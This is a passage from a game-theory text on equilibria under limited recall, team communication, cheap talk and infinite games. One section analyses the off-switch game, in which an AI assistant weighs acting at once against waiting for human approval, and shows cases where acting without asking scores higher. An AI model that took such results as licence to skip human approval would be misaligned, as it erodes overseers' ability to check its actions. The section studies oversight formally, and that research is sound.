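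Let $s_j$ be the probability that both of Bob's picks are $j$, and let $a_j$ be the probability that Alice guesses $j$. Then

$$EU_B=2\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j(1-a_j)-1 .$$

In any best response, Bob's picks agree with probability 1. Let $a_{\min}$ be the probability of the number Alice guesses least often, which is at most $1/k$. Bob can win with probability $1-a_{\min}$ by always picking that number. Any other policy wins with probability at most $(1-a_{\min})\sum_j s_j$, which is less than $1-a_{\min}$ if his picks sometimes differ.

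For the picks to agree with certainty, each note Bob uses must always lead him to the same number. Two numbers can't share a note, so he can use at most $m$ numbers.

Now suppose that $m<k$ and the game has an equilibrium. Alice's best response is to guess the number Bob uses most, or to randomise among several if they tie. She therefore never guesses a number he doesn't use, and there is at least one such number. Bob would gain by switching to it, because he would then win every time, whereas in the supposed equilibrium Alice guesses correctly with probability at least $1/m$. This contradicts the assumption, so no equilibrium exists.

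If $m\ge k$, Bob can have a separate note for each number. Suppose he picks a number uniformly at random, writes the matching note and later picks the same number, while Alice guesses uniformly. Every guess is right with probability $1/k$, so Alice can't gain by changing her rule. Against a uniform guess, Bob can win with probability at most $1-1/k$, which he already achieves. These rules are therefore an equilibrium, with a payoff of $1-2/k$ for Bob.

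If a note is a string of $L$ binary symbols, the condition is $2^L\ge k$. With 1,000 numbers, ten symbols are enough because they allow 1,024 notes, but nine allow only 512.

The arrows in the diagram are the same for all values of $m$ and $k$. They run from the first pick to the note and from the note to the second pick, and Bob's payoff depends on both picks and Alice's guess. A test that uses only the arrows therefore cannot determine whether this game has an equilibrium. Bob lacks sufficient recall even when he has enough notes, because each of his picks depends on the rule for the other, so this is another game that has an equilibrium without sufficient recall.

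Writing the note before the first pick doesn't change the number of notes Bob needs. If he sees the note at both picks, it works as a shared draw made before play, but each note can still lead him to only one number, so the draw needs at least $k$ possible values.

Alice must not see the note, just as she must not see a shared draw. If she could see the note, there would be no equilibrium for any number of notes, because she would guess whichever number it identified.

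Unreliable notes have a similar effect. If Bob might misread any note as any other, his picks are certain to agree only if he always uses the same number. The game then has no exact equilibrium, however many notes there are. But when he has $k$ notes and misreads them with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and both players use the uniform policies, Bob could gain less than $2\varepsilon$ by changing his policy and Alice could gain nothing by changing hers.

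The lack of an equilibrium can therefore matter little in practice. With 1,000 numbers and 512 notes, Bob could use 512 of the numbers equally often while Alice guesses uniformly among all 1,000. Bob's policy is then a best response, and Alice could gain only about 0.002 by limiting her guesses to the numbers he uses.

### Teams that share only part of what they know

Bob and his note could also represent two teammates, one of whom sends a message to the other. When nobody opposes the team, an equilibrium always exists, so the question is how much a message is worth.

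Detwarasiti and Shachter's shipyard, with its supervisor and its two managers who don't know each other's price, gives an example. The West manager's price is high with probability 1/4. The East manager's price is high with probability 0.9 if the West price is high, and 0.1 if it is low. If the supervisor doesn't move equipment to the old dock, the profits from accepting the offers are:

| West price | East price | Accept neither | West only | East only | Both |
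|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0 | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| high | low | 0 | 11 | 1 | −3 |
| low | high | 0 | 9 | 19 | 13 |
| low | low | 0 | 9 | 1 | −5 |

The supervisor has two deterministic rules and each manager has 16, which makes 512 combinations. Detwarasiti and Shachter checked them all and found that the highest expected profit is 11.3. In the combination that achieves it, the supervisor leaves the equipment in place, the East manager accepts only a high price, and the West manager accepts only a low one. The West manager turns down a high price because it suggests that the East manager has been offered one too, and building both ships is less profitable than building only the East one.

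Without a message between the managers, the expected profit calculated from the same figures is 11.325 before rounding. If the West manager could tell the East manager whether the West price was high, the expected profit would rise only to 11.35. If the East manager could tell the West manager about the East price instead, it would rise to 12.05, which is as much as the firm could expect if both managers knew both prices. Both messages are a single yes or no, but the second is far more valuable because the West manager should accept exactly when the East price is low. Observing the East price would also increase the number of deterministic rules available to the West manager from 16 to 256, and the number of combinations from 512 to 8,192.

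Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* introduced the term "limited-memory influence diagram", or LIMID, for a diagram in which decisions need not have access to everything that was known earlier. They proposed LIMIDs for problems with several decision-makers or limits on memory. Their algorithm, single policy updating, starts from any set of decision rules and improves them one at a time.

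In the shipyard problem, this algorithm can stop too early. Detwarasiti and Shachter started from random choices and tried all six orders of updating the three rules. Only two orders reached 11.3, and the other four stopped at 10.8. One plan worth 10.8 is to move the equipment, have the West manager accept either price and have the East manager accept only a high one. As in the stop-or-go problem, the algorithm gets stuck because it doesn't improve rules that are never used, in this case the managers' rules for when the equipment stays.

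Detwarasiti and Shachter avoid this by optimising each manager's rule as if the supervisor chose at random, so that both cases have positive probability. Their method reached 11.3 in all six orders. It does not guarantee an optimal plan in general, because the managers' rules still depend on each other.

In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove that finding exact solutions to these diagrams is NP-hard even if the graph has low treewidth and each variable has a bounded number of values. Their algorithm nevertheless solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ possible solutions.

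Giving a team a choice about what to share can make its problem harder to solve. Liu and colleagues study teams that choose both what to tell each other and what to do, when sharing can carry a penalty. They classify these problems by who knows what and when. In a quasi-classical information structure, if one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows what the first knew. They show that problems without this property are intractable in general.

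A quasi-classical problem can stop being quasi-classical when agents choose what to share, because an agent's choice may depend on private facts that the others don't learn when they see the result. Liu and colleagues give conditions that keep the problem quasi-classical, and show that violating them can make it hard. For several examples that meet the conditions, they give algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

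A quasi-classical structure doesn't guarantee sufficient recall. The structure of the two managers choosing between suppliers is quasi-classical because neither manager's choice affects what the other sees, but the managers lack sufficient recall when treated as one agent.

The results so far concern the best that a team could do. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models actually share information. They took problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and for each identified a set of facts that were all necessary and together sufficient for a correct decision. On average, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were split among different models than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the models also had to find the facts in the documents.

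The best way to organise the conversation depended on who knew what. In the legal problems, Park and colleagues compared letting each speaker choose the next with having everyone reply at once. Choosing the next speaker scored 3.9 points higher when the whole team already had one of the facts, but 9.8 points lower when the team had an extra member who knew none of them. Limits on message length may explain some of the lost performance, but training the models improved their decisions, which suggests they had also been using their messages poorly.

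### Observations that an agent can ignore

Adding messages makes decision rules larger, so it is useful to know which observations one can remove. Milch and Koller call a set of observations $X$ ignorable at agent $i$'s decision $D$ if the agent always has an optimal rule that doesn't use it, whatever the probabilities, the payoffs and the rules at other decisions. This is the case exactly when

$$X\;\perp\;U^i\cap \mathrm{Desc}_D\;\big|\;(\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\})\setminus X .$$

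In words, once the agent knows its action and its other observations, $X$ tells it nothing more about its payoffs downstream of $D$.

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs*, by Nilsson and Lauritzen, applies a similar idea to single-agent problems by converting an influence diagram into a LIMID that shows only the information needed to choose well. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, gives the first complete graphical test of whether an observation can be valuable in a diagram with several decisions. The test applies when the decision rules can be optimised one at a time in a suitable order.

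Milch and Koller call removing observations from a multi-agent diagram safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original. Removing ignorable observations one decision at a time is safe, but it can miss simplifications. In their example of a film star who avoids a robot, neither can ignore the restaurant signs while the other might use them. But neither would gain from being the only one to see the signs, so removing both observations is safe.

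To find such cases, their second algorithm starts with no observations at all. It goes through each decision's original observations, restores those that aren't ignorable, and repeats this until nothing changes. They apply it to a version of the road-building game in which owners see every building to the north. An owner in row $r$ then has $3^{2r-1}$ contexts, which is more than a billion in the tenth row. The first algorithm removes no observations, because owners across the road from each other see the same buildings and might both use them. The second keeps only the two nearest buildings and the owner's private information, which leaves at most 27 contexts.

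Safe removal guarantees that any equilibrium one finds is genuine, but it can eliminate others. In another example, the film star no longer minds the robot and just wants the best food. The robot knows which restaurant is better but only wants to eat where the star does. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing. In one equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows, so both get what they want.

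The robot doesn't care about food, so its knowledge of the restaurants is ignorable. If we remove that knowledge, the star learns nothing from the robot's choice and can ignore it too. If each restaurant is equally likely to be better, the star then gets the better food only half the time, and the robot is no better off. Milch and Koller report that in some games, removing ignorable information eliminates an equilibrium that every agent would prefer.

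In a team, dropping an ignorable observation can't lower the best achievable payoff. Team members all share the same payoff, so replacing one rule in an optimal plan with an equally good rule that ignores the observation leaves everyone's payoff unchanged. The robot and the star have different payoffs, so a change that doesn't lower the robot's payoff can still lower the star's.

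## Costless messages between agents

Forgetful Bob's game had no equilibrium when he had too few notes to choose from. If all domains are finite and every agent has perfect recall, however, an equilibrium exists whatever messages the agents can send, and adding messages can only change which equilibria exist. The simplest case is cheap talk, which consists of costless, non-binding messages that do not directly enter any agent's utility function. In the hiring game, a degree lowers the worker's payoff even if the firm ignores it, whereas a cheap-talk message affects payoffs only if an agent acts on it.

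### Babbling

Adding cheap talk to a finite game with perfect recall never removes an equilibrium outcome. Agents can still play any equilibrium of the original game if every sender chooses messages at random, regardless of what it has seen, and every agent ignores all messages when it acts. The outcome is then the same as before.

No agent can gain by deviating alone. The others ignore its messages, so sending different ones has no effect. The messages it receives are random and carry no information about the game. Acting on them only means choosing at random among policies it already had, none of which gives it more than its equilibrium payoff. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, that every cheap-talk game has one.

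The proof needs perfect recall because a forgetful agent could leave itself a message and read it later. It also assumes that being able to send messages doesn't let the sender observe anything new when it acts.

Similarly, if a sender gains an extra message, everyone can treat it as a synonym for an old one, so every equilibrium outcome from the smaller message set is still possible. Adding messages therefore can't make an agent's best equilibrium worse, but it can lower the agent's payoff in its worst equilibrium.

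Suppose an adviser knows which of two bold plans would suit a client, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The client gets 3 from the right plan, −3 from the wrong one and 1 from a compromise. The adviser gets 1 if the client compromises and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the client compromises, since either bold plan is worth 0 on average. If the adviser can send one of two messages, there is also an equilibrium in which it names the right plan and the client follows the advice. The adviser has no reason to lie, since it gets 0 whichever plan it names, but it would get 1 if it could not communicate.

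### Added observations

Unlike hearing a message, seeing a real event can destroy an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, the second player wins if the coins differ, and in the only equilibrium both players toss fair coins and expect a payoff of 0. If we add an arrow from the first player's choice to the second's, the second player can see the first coin and always choose the other side, so the first player loses every time. Ignoring the first coin and tossing a fair one is no longer a best response for the second player.

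If the first player only announced a side before choosing, the expected payoffs would stay at 0, because each player could guarantee at least 0 by ignoring the announcement and tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs add up to 0. Wolitzky shows similarly that when an informed sender and an uninformed receiver have exactly opposed payoffs, every equilibrium gives them the same expected payoffs as babbling. The receiver can get the babbling payoff by ignoring the sender, and the sender can prevent the receiver from getting more by sending messages at random.

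In the hiring game, if the firm can see the worker's temperament, it hires every hard worker, and neither of the original equilibrium outcomes survives. If the worker can instead make a free claim to be hard-working, both outcomes survive and no new ones appear. Lazy workers still never study, so the firm would lose on average by hiring all non-graduates. If some claim gave a non-graduate a positive chance of a job, all non-graduates would make whichever claims gave the best chance, and the firm would lose by hiring after at least one of those claims. It would then reject every non-graduate who made that claim, so the claim couldn't have given the best chance.

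### When interests coincide

A message is most useful when the sender and receiver want the same thing. Suppose there are three equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses one of three actions. Both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

| Available messages | Value of the best equilibrium | Value of babbling |
|---|---|---|
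| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1/3 |

With $m$ messages, a deterministic receiver can take at most $m$ different actions, so it can be right in at most $m$ states. Randomising can't improve on this, because the players share a payoff and some deterministic pair of policies is always optimal. With two messages, the sender can use one for the first state and the other for the remaining two, and the receiver can respond with the first and second actions, respectively. The sender can't do better in the third state, since neither message leads to the third action.

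The diagram is the same for every number of messages, as in the game with Bob's notes. The number of useful messages is limited, because one message can replace two that get the same response. A response that is optimal after each of the two is also optimal when the receiver knows only that the sender would have sent one of them.

### When interests partly differ

Most conversations fall between common and opposed interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, which Wolitzky presents in detail, covers this middle ground. The sender sees a number $\theta$, the receiver chooses a number $a$, and their payoffs are

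$$u_R=-(\theta-a)^2,\qquad u_S=-(\theta+b-a)^2 .$$

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias $b>0$.

In a finite example from the lecture, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. The sender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because its ideal action, 3/16, is closer to 1/4 than to 0.

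Vaguer messages can still convey information. Suppose the states are equally likely and the sender reports only whether the state is 0. The receiver chooses 0 or 1/2, the average of the other three states. A sender who sees 0 no longer gains by exaggerating, because the only higher action, 1/2, is 5/16 from its ideal action, while 0 is 3/16 away. In the other states the sender prefers 1/2, so it reports truthfully there too. The receiver's expected squared error is 2/64, compared with 5/64 under babbling.

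Some vague reports are not credible. If the sender reported whether the state was in the lower or upper half, the receiver would choose 1/8 or 5/8. A sender who saw 1/4 would want 7/16, which is closer to 5/8, so it would claim that the state was in the upper half. This report would become credible if 1/4 and 3/4 were likely enough compared with the other two states. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, for example, the receiver would choose 0.2 or 0.7, and 0.2 is closer to 7/16.

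Crawford and Sobel let the state be any number from 0 to 1, so the game is infinite, but each equilibrium still leads to finitely many different actions. If the receiver chooses $a$ after one message and a higher action $a'$ after another, the sender prefers whichever is closer to $\theta+b$. The sender therefore prefers the lower action when the state is below some threshold and the higher action when it is above. As a result, the receiver learns from each message only which interval contains the state.

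Let the cut-offs be $0=\theta_0<\theta_1<\dots<\theta_N=1$, and suppose that all states are equally likely. The receiver responds to each interval with its midpoint. A sender exactly at a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, so its ideal action lies halfway between them:

$$\theta_n+b=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2}+\frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right).$$

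Rearranging gives

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b .$$

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by $4b$, and high reports are vaguer than low ones. If the first interval has length $\ell$, the lengths add up to $N\ell+2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ is positive, an equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists exactly when

$$2bN(N-1)<1 .$$

With a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. Two intervals are possible below 1/4, three below 1/12 and four below 1/24. At a bias of 1/20, these are the only equilibrium outcomes:

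| Intervals | Cut-offs | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.016 |

The sender needs at least three messages to produce the outcome in the last row. A fourth message adds no new outcome, because the sender would either never use it or get the same response to it as to another message. The conflict of interest limits how many messages are useful here, whereas in the common-interest game the limit is set by the number of states.

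### A sender who always wants the same thing

A worker's costless claim in the hiring game doesn't inform the firm because every worker wants the firm to make the same decision. However, Wolitzky gives examples in which a sender's preferences don't depend on the state but its messages are still informative.

In an example due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller knows how much the buyer would value each good, and only cares whether the buyer buys. The two values and the value of buying nothing are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without a message, the buyer expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie because naming either good leads to the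 same chance of a sale.

Lipnowski and Ravid give another example, a finite game. The state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses 0, 1 or 2. The sender's payoff is the number chosen. The receiver gets 1/3 for matching the state, −1 for choosing the wrong non-zero number and 0 for choosing 0. It is therefore willing to choose 1 or 2 only if that number matches the state with probability at least 3/4, given its beliefs. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0 and both players get 0.

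Now suppose the sender always says "2" in state 2, and also says "2" a third of the time in state 1. After "1", the receiver knows the state is 1 and chooses 1. After "2", state 2 has probability 3/4, so the receiver is indifferent between 2 and 0 and can choose each half the time. If it does, either message gives the sender an average payoff of 1, so the sender has no reason to change its rule. The receiver's expected payoff is 1/9.

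If the sender could commit to the same rule in advance, the receiver could always choose 2 after hearing "2", and the sender would expect 5/3. Without commitment, the sender would then say "2" in both states, making the message uninformative. Wolitzky also questions how robust the equilibrium without commitment is. It requires the sender to choose between two equally good messages with probabilities that depend on the state, even though the state doesn't affect its payoff. If the sender had even a slight private preference for one of the receiver's actions, that preference would presumably determine its message instead.

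### When both sides have something to tell

*Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (Amitai, 1996) studies two players who can talk for as long as they like. In each round, both players simultaneously send a message from the same finite set, and after the conversation both act. Amitai cites a result by Aumann and Hart that if only one player has private information, the equilibria are the same for any set of at least two messages. This is plausible because a player with two messages and enough rounds can encode anything in binary.

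The size of the message set can matter if both players have private information. Amitai shows that for every number $n$, some game has equilibrium payoffs that players can reach with a set of $n$ messages but not with a smaller set, however long they talk.

In his example, each player privately learns a number from 1 to 3, with all combinations equally likely. Each then guesses the other's number. If both are right, both get 1. If the two private numbers are equal and only one player is right, that player wins 3 from the other. In all other cases, both get 0.

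With three messages, both players can reveal their numbers in the first round and get 1. A player who lies makes the other guess wrong, and then gets 3 if their numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Before the exchange, the chance of equal numbers is 1/3, so lying also yields 1 on average and neither player gains by it.

With two messages, no equilibrium gives both players 1 for certain. To get that payoff, they would have to reveal everything, which takes more than one round. Suppose that in the first informative round, the second player's message makes some number more likely than before. A first player with that number now believes that the two numbers are equal with probability above 1/3, and gains by lying if it has not yet fully revealed its number. To prevent this, first players with that number must fully reveal it in the same round. But the second player's other message makes a different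 number more likely, so first players with that number must fully reveal it in that round too. The first player would therefore have to separate all three numbers in one round, which is impossible with two messages.

Revealing a number over several rounds fails because each player learns something before it has finished revealing its own. Sending two binary messages together would solve the problem, since they allow four combinations in a single exchange. When choosing message sets for a diagram, one therefore has to consider how much the players can communicate at once and in total.

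### Messages between a human and an assistant

In the partially observable off-switch game, an AI assistant can act without asking or wait for approval from a human who sees different things. Garber and colleagues look for jointly optimal policies, meaning a pair that maximizes the payoff the human and the assistant share. Such a pair is always a Nash equilibrium, but the game can also have worse equilibria, including babbling ones.

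Without messages, the assistant may do better by not always waiting. In one example, it has a piece of code that would delete some files for the human. The code is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows which, but only the human knows which system the computer has, and again each is equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

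| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| old system | 3 | −5 |
| new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should approve only on the new system, for an expected payoff of 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. The human then knows that a request for approval means new code and should still approve only on the new system, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. If the assistant could say which code it had, it could always wait and the payoff would be 2.

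In general, if the assistant has a different message for everything it might see, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, because the human then knows everything relevant that either of them knows. If the human has enough messages instead, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. A larger message set can't lower the best expected payoff, because the players can choose not to use the extra messages.

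A small increase in the number of messages can nevertheless make the assistant wait less. The next example slightly changes one of Garber and colleagues', for a reason given below. The assistant sees $x$, $y$ or $z$, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The human sees one of four equally likely numbers and can't send messages. Acting gives these payoffs:

| The human sees | Assistant sees $x$ | Assistant sees $y$ | Assistant sees $z$ |
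|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −40 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −40 | 20 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

| Assistant's messages | Best policy for the assistant | How often it waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always wait | always | 7.5 |
| 2 | report $x$ or $y$ and wait, but act at once on $z$ | half the time | 9.875 |
| 3 | report what it sees and wait | always | 10.25 |

With one message, the human can't tell the cases apart and approves only after seeing 4. With two messages, the assistant distinguishes $x$ from $y$, where a mistake causes a large loss. It doesn't need the human for $z$, because acting then loses at most 1.5. A third message lets the human avoid these smaller losses too.

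In the original example, the two entries of −1.5 are −2. With those values, the assistant could do equally well with two messages by always waiting, using one message for $x$ and the other for $y$ or $z$. Both policies would be worth 9.75, so an optimal assistant would not have to wait less. Changing the entries to −1.5 breaks the tie and gives the result that Garber and colleagues claim. Making $x$ and $y$ rarer and scaling the payoffs to match can make the share of cases in which the assistant waits arbitrarily small.

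Messages from the human can have the opposite effect. In another example, letting the human send one of two messages raises the best expected payoff from 1 to 1.3, and the assistant waits 2/5 of the time instead of 1/5. The assistant learns from the human's message when it is worth asking.

These results assume that the human draws the right conclusion when the assistant waits. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides only from their own observation, without asking why the assistant waited. Extra information can then lower the payoff. In this example, all six cases are equally likely and the assistant sees the column:

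| Case | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can only tell whether the case is 3, they approve in the other two because acting is worth 1/4 on average. The assistant responds by waiting on A and switching itself off on B, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2. If the human can tell all three cases apart, they refuse in case 2, where acting is worth −1/2 on average. The assistant can then do no better than wait, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. A human who knew that the assistant waits only on A would still approve in case 2.

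### Which equilibrium to expect

Cheap talk usually adds equilibria without removing any, so there must be some other reason to expect a particular equilibrium. The usual refinements help less here than they do with threats that are never carried out. In the three-state game, suppose the sender chooses among its messages with equal probability and the receiver does the same with its actions. Every message and action already has positive probability, so this babbling equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, even though both players would prefer the equilibrium worth 1.

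The players may also fail to coordinate on what the messages mean. With three messages, there are six ways to assign a different message to each state, all equally good if both players use the same assignment. If each player independently picked an assignment at random, the action would match the state only a third of the time, as it does under babbling. People who already share a language can avoid this problem by using words in their ordinary sense.

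In Crawford and Sobel's model with these payoffs, the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus $b^2$, so both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for expecting that equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who require that a sender in the lowest state would not gain from being able to prove the state. An admission that the state is 0 seems credible because everyone knows the sender wants a higher action.

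At a bias of 1/20, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.05. Proving the state would lead to an action of 0, which is 0.05 too low. The lowest action in the three-interval equilibrium is 1/15, which is only about 0.017 too high, so the sender has no reason to prove the state. The lowest action is 0.15 too high in the two-interval equilibrium and 0.45 too high under babbling. The sender would do better by proving the state in both cases, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes the test.

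Chen, Kartik and Sobel also derive this condition from assumptions about behaviour. They require messages to increase with the state and actions to increase with the message. They then assume either that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous with some probability, or that lying has a cost, and let these probabilities or costs shrink towards zero. Wolitzky notes that it isn't clear how far the ordering requirement and the assumption about honesty or lying costs would each work without the other.

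The most informative equilibrium is less convincing when the sender, like the adviser who wants a compromise, would rather say nothing. Staying silent may not get the sender the babbling outcome, because the definition of equilibrium allows the client to treat silence as a recommendation of one of the bold plans. Wolitzky points out that standard refinements don't rule this out.

### An experiment with larger and smaller message sets

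Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested whether the number of messages affects behaviour even when theory predicts the same outcome. In their games, the state has two parts (left or right, and up or down), and all four combinations are equally likely. Two senders see the state and send messages at the same time. The receiver then chooses one of four actions.

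In their main game, matching the state gives the receiver 50 and each sender 20. For example, these are the payoffs when the state is left and up:

| Receiver's choice | Receiver gets | First sender gets | Second sender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| left and up | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| left and down | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| right and up | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| right and down | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each sender would like to mislead the receiver about a different part of the state. The receiver can therefore learn the whole state by listening to the first sender only about left or right, and to the second only about up or down. If the second sender truthfully says "up", the first gets 20 by saying "left" and 0 by saying "right". The same kind of argument works for both senders in all four states. With the first sender alone, the most informative equilibrium would reveal only whether the state was left and up.

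The equilibrium requires the senders to trust each other. When the state is left and down, the first sender prefers honesty only if it believes the second is honest with probability at least 9/13, or about 69%.

There were eight games. In five of them, each sender had four messages, one for each action, and two of those five games had only one sender. The other three games had two senders with two messages each. In the two-message version of the main game, one sender could say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down". Full revelation is an equilibrium with either message set, but senders with four messages can contradict each other, so the receiver has to decide whom to believe about what.

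Receivers generally identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. With four messages, senders closely followed the fully revealing equilibrium in a game where they benefited from being honest about their own part of the state regardless of what the other sender did. They followed it less often when that benefit depended on the other sender's honesty.

When senders were restricted to two messages, receivers followed the recommendations almost every time. Senders also told the truth about their own part significantly more often, especially in games where they had often not done so with four messages. The smaller set removed the possibility of contradictory messages, which left the players with less to coordinate on, but it did not add an equilibrium outcome here.

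One of the two-message games left out the state "right and down", so the messages "right" and "down" could not both be true. To keep the senders honest, the receiver would have to respond to this pair by choosing "left and up" at least 4/5 of the time, as if both senders were probably wrong. Yet a receiver who thinks that one sender erred or lied should expect the other message to be true. In the experiment, senders followed this truthful equilibrium less often than when all four states were possible, and receivers who got the impossible pair did not respond as it requires.

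The games were deliberately simple, and people may reveal less in more complex ones. Lai and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Vespa and Wilson, with a larger set of states arranged on circles, senders usually exaggerated and revealed only part of what they knew.

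## Infinite sets of messages, types and actions

Two players each name a whole number at the same time. The larger number wins a prize of 1, and if the numbers are equal the players split it. This game has no equilibrium, even if the players randomise. Whatever policy the opponent uses, the chance that the opponent names a number above $N$ shrinks to 0 as $N$ grows. A player can therefore win with probability as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, each player would have to expect a payoff of 1, but there is only 1 to share. There isn't even an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than, say, 0.4 by changing policy, because each would then have to expect at least 0.6.

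Capping the numbers restores an equilibrium. If no number may exceed $K$, both players name $K$ and get 1/2 each, since a smaller number would lose to $K$. This is the only equilibrium, however large $K$ is.

### What the existence proof needs

The existence proof for finite games guarantees best responses by assuming that expected utility is continuous and the set of mixed policies is compact. A set of policies is compact if every sequence of policies in it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. In the number-naming game, the set of mixed policies isn't compact, because the sequence "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on has no such subsequence.

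A game with compact sets of actions can still have no equilibrium. Suppose the players instead choose numbers from 0 to 1, and the larger one wins, except that exactly 1 loses to anything smaller. The set of actions is now compact, but a player's payoff drops suddenly at 1. Every number below 1 is worse than some slightly larger one, so the argument from the whole-number game applies again and there is no equilibrium. Glicksberg's extension of Nash's theorem to infinite games requires both compact sets of actions and continuous payoffs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many games with discontinuous payoffs have equilibria.

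An infinite set of messages does not cause this problem if the messages don't directly affect payoffs. Suppose the players name whole numbers only as talk before another game. If that game has an equilibrium, they can still play it and babble, for example by always saying "1" and ignoring what the others say. All messages then give the sender the same payoff, so any of them is a best response.

Senders may also have little use for infinitely many messages. In *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015) extend Crawford and Sobel's result about a biased sender to any probability distribution over a numerical state. They show that the receiver's equilibrium actions must be more than twice the bias apart. If the state lies between 0 and 1 and the bias is 1/20, the receiver can therefore use at most ten different actions, even if the sender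 can send any real number.

### Decision rules for continuous observations

An agent that observes a real number has too many possible contexts to list in a table, so its decision rule is a function of that number. The function must be measurable, which roughly means that for any set of actions, the probability of choosing from that set has a well-defined average over the contexts. Otherwise expected utility, which is now an integral, may not exist. Game theorists call what an agent privately observes its type.

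It is hard to make a set of such rules compact while keeping payoffs continuous. Suppose two agents see the same random number $x$ between 0 and 1, choose heads or tails, and each get a payoff of 1 if their choices match. Under the rule $r_n$, an agent chooses heads exactly when the $n$th binary digit of $x$ is 0. If both agents use $r_n$, their choices always match.

As $n$ grows, $r_n$ switches between heads and tails over ever shorter intervals of $x$. For large $n$, it gives heads on about half of any fixed interval and tails on the rest, so the natural limit is a rule that tosses a fair coin whatever $x$ is. Two agents who both use $r_n$ have an expected payoff of 1 for every $n$, but in the limit they toss separate coins and match only half the time, so their expected payoff falls to 1/2.

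Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, found conditions that exclude such jumps. They describe an agent's behaviour by the joint distribution of its type and action, and prove that an equilibrium exists if the sets of actions are compact, payoffs are continuous in the actions, and the types satisfy a condition called absolute continuity of information. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, state this condition in terms of a comparison case where the agents' types and any hidden state are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. Any event that has probability 0 in that case must also have probability 0 in the actual game.

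The two agents who see the same $x$ violate this condition because their types are always equal, whereas two independent draws from a continuous distribution are equal with probability 0. If each agent instead saw $x$ with its own normally distributed error, the condition would hold. Even small errors would make the agents' distant digits almost independent, so coordinating on a distant digit would hardly work. The payoff from $r_n$ would approach 1/2 as $n$ grew, with no jump at the limit.

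The condition also holds when types are independent or there are only countably many of them. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, strengthened the existence theorem and stated it in terms of ordinary decision rules. A game that violates the condition can still have an equilibrium. For example, the agents who both see $x$ can always choose heads.

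Continuous types can also make randomising unnecessary, and Milgrom and Weber prove a separate theorem on deterministic equilibria. In matching pennies, suppose each player privately sees an irrelevant number, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If each player chooses heads when its number is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, neither randomises, but each is as unpredictable to the other as if it had tossed a coin.

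Kojevnikov and Song extend the approach to agents without a common prior. In one of their examples, each of two agents expects the other's type to be normally distributed around a fixed fraction of its own, but they disagree about the variance. No common prior could produce both beliefs, but the beliefs still satisfy the extended condition. Without a common prior, there is no agreed set of types with probability 0 to ignore, so their definition of equilibrium requires every type to behave optimally.

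### Games with no measurable equilibrium

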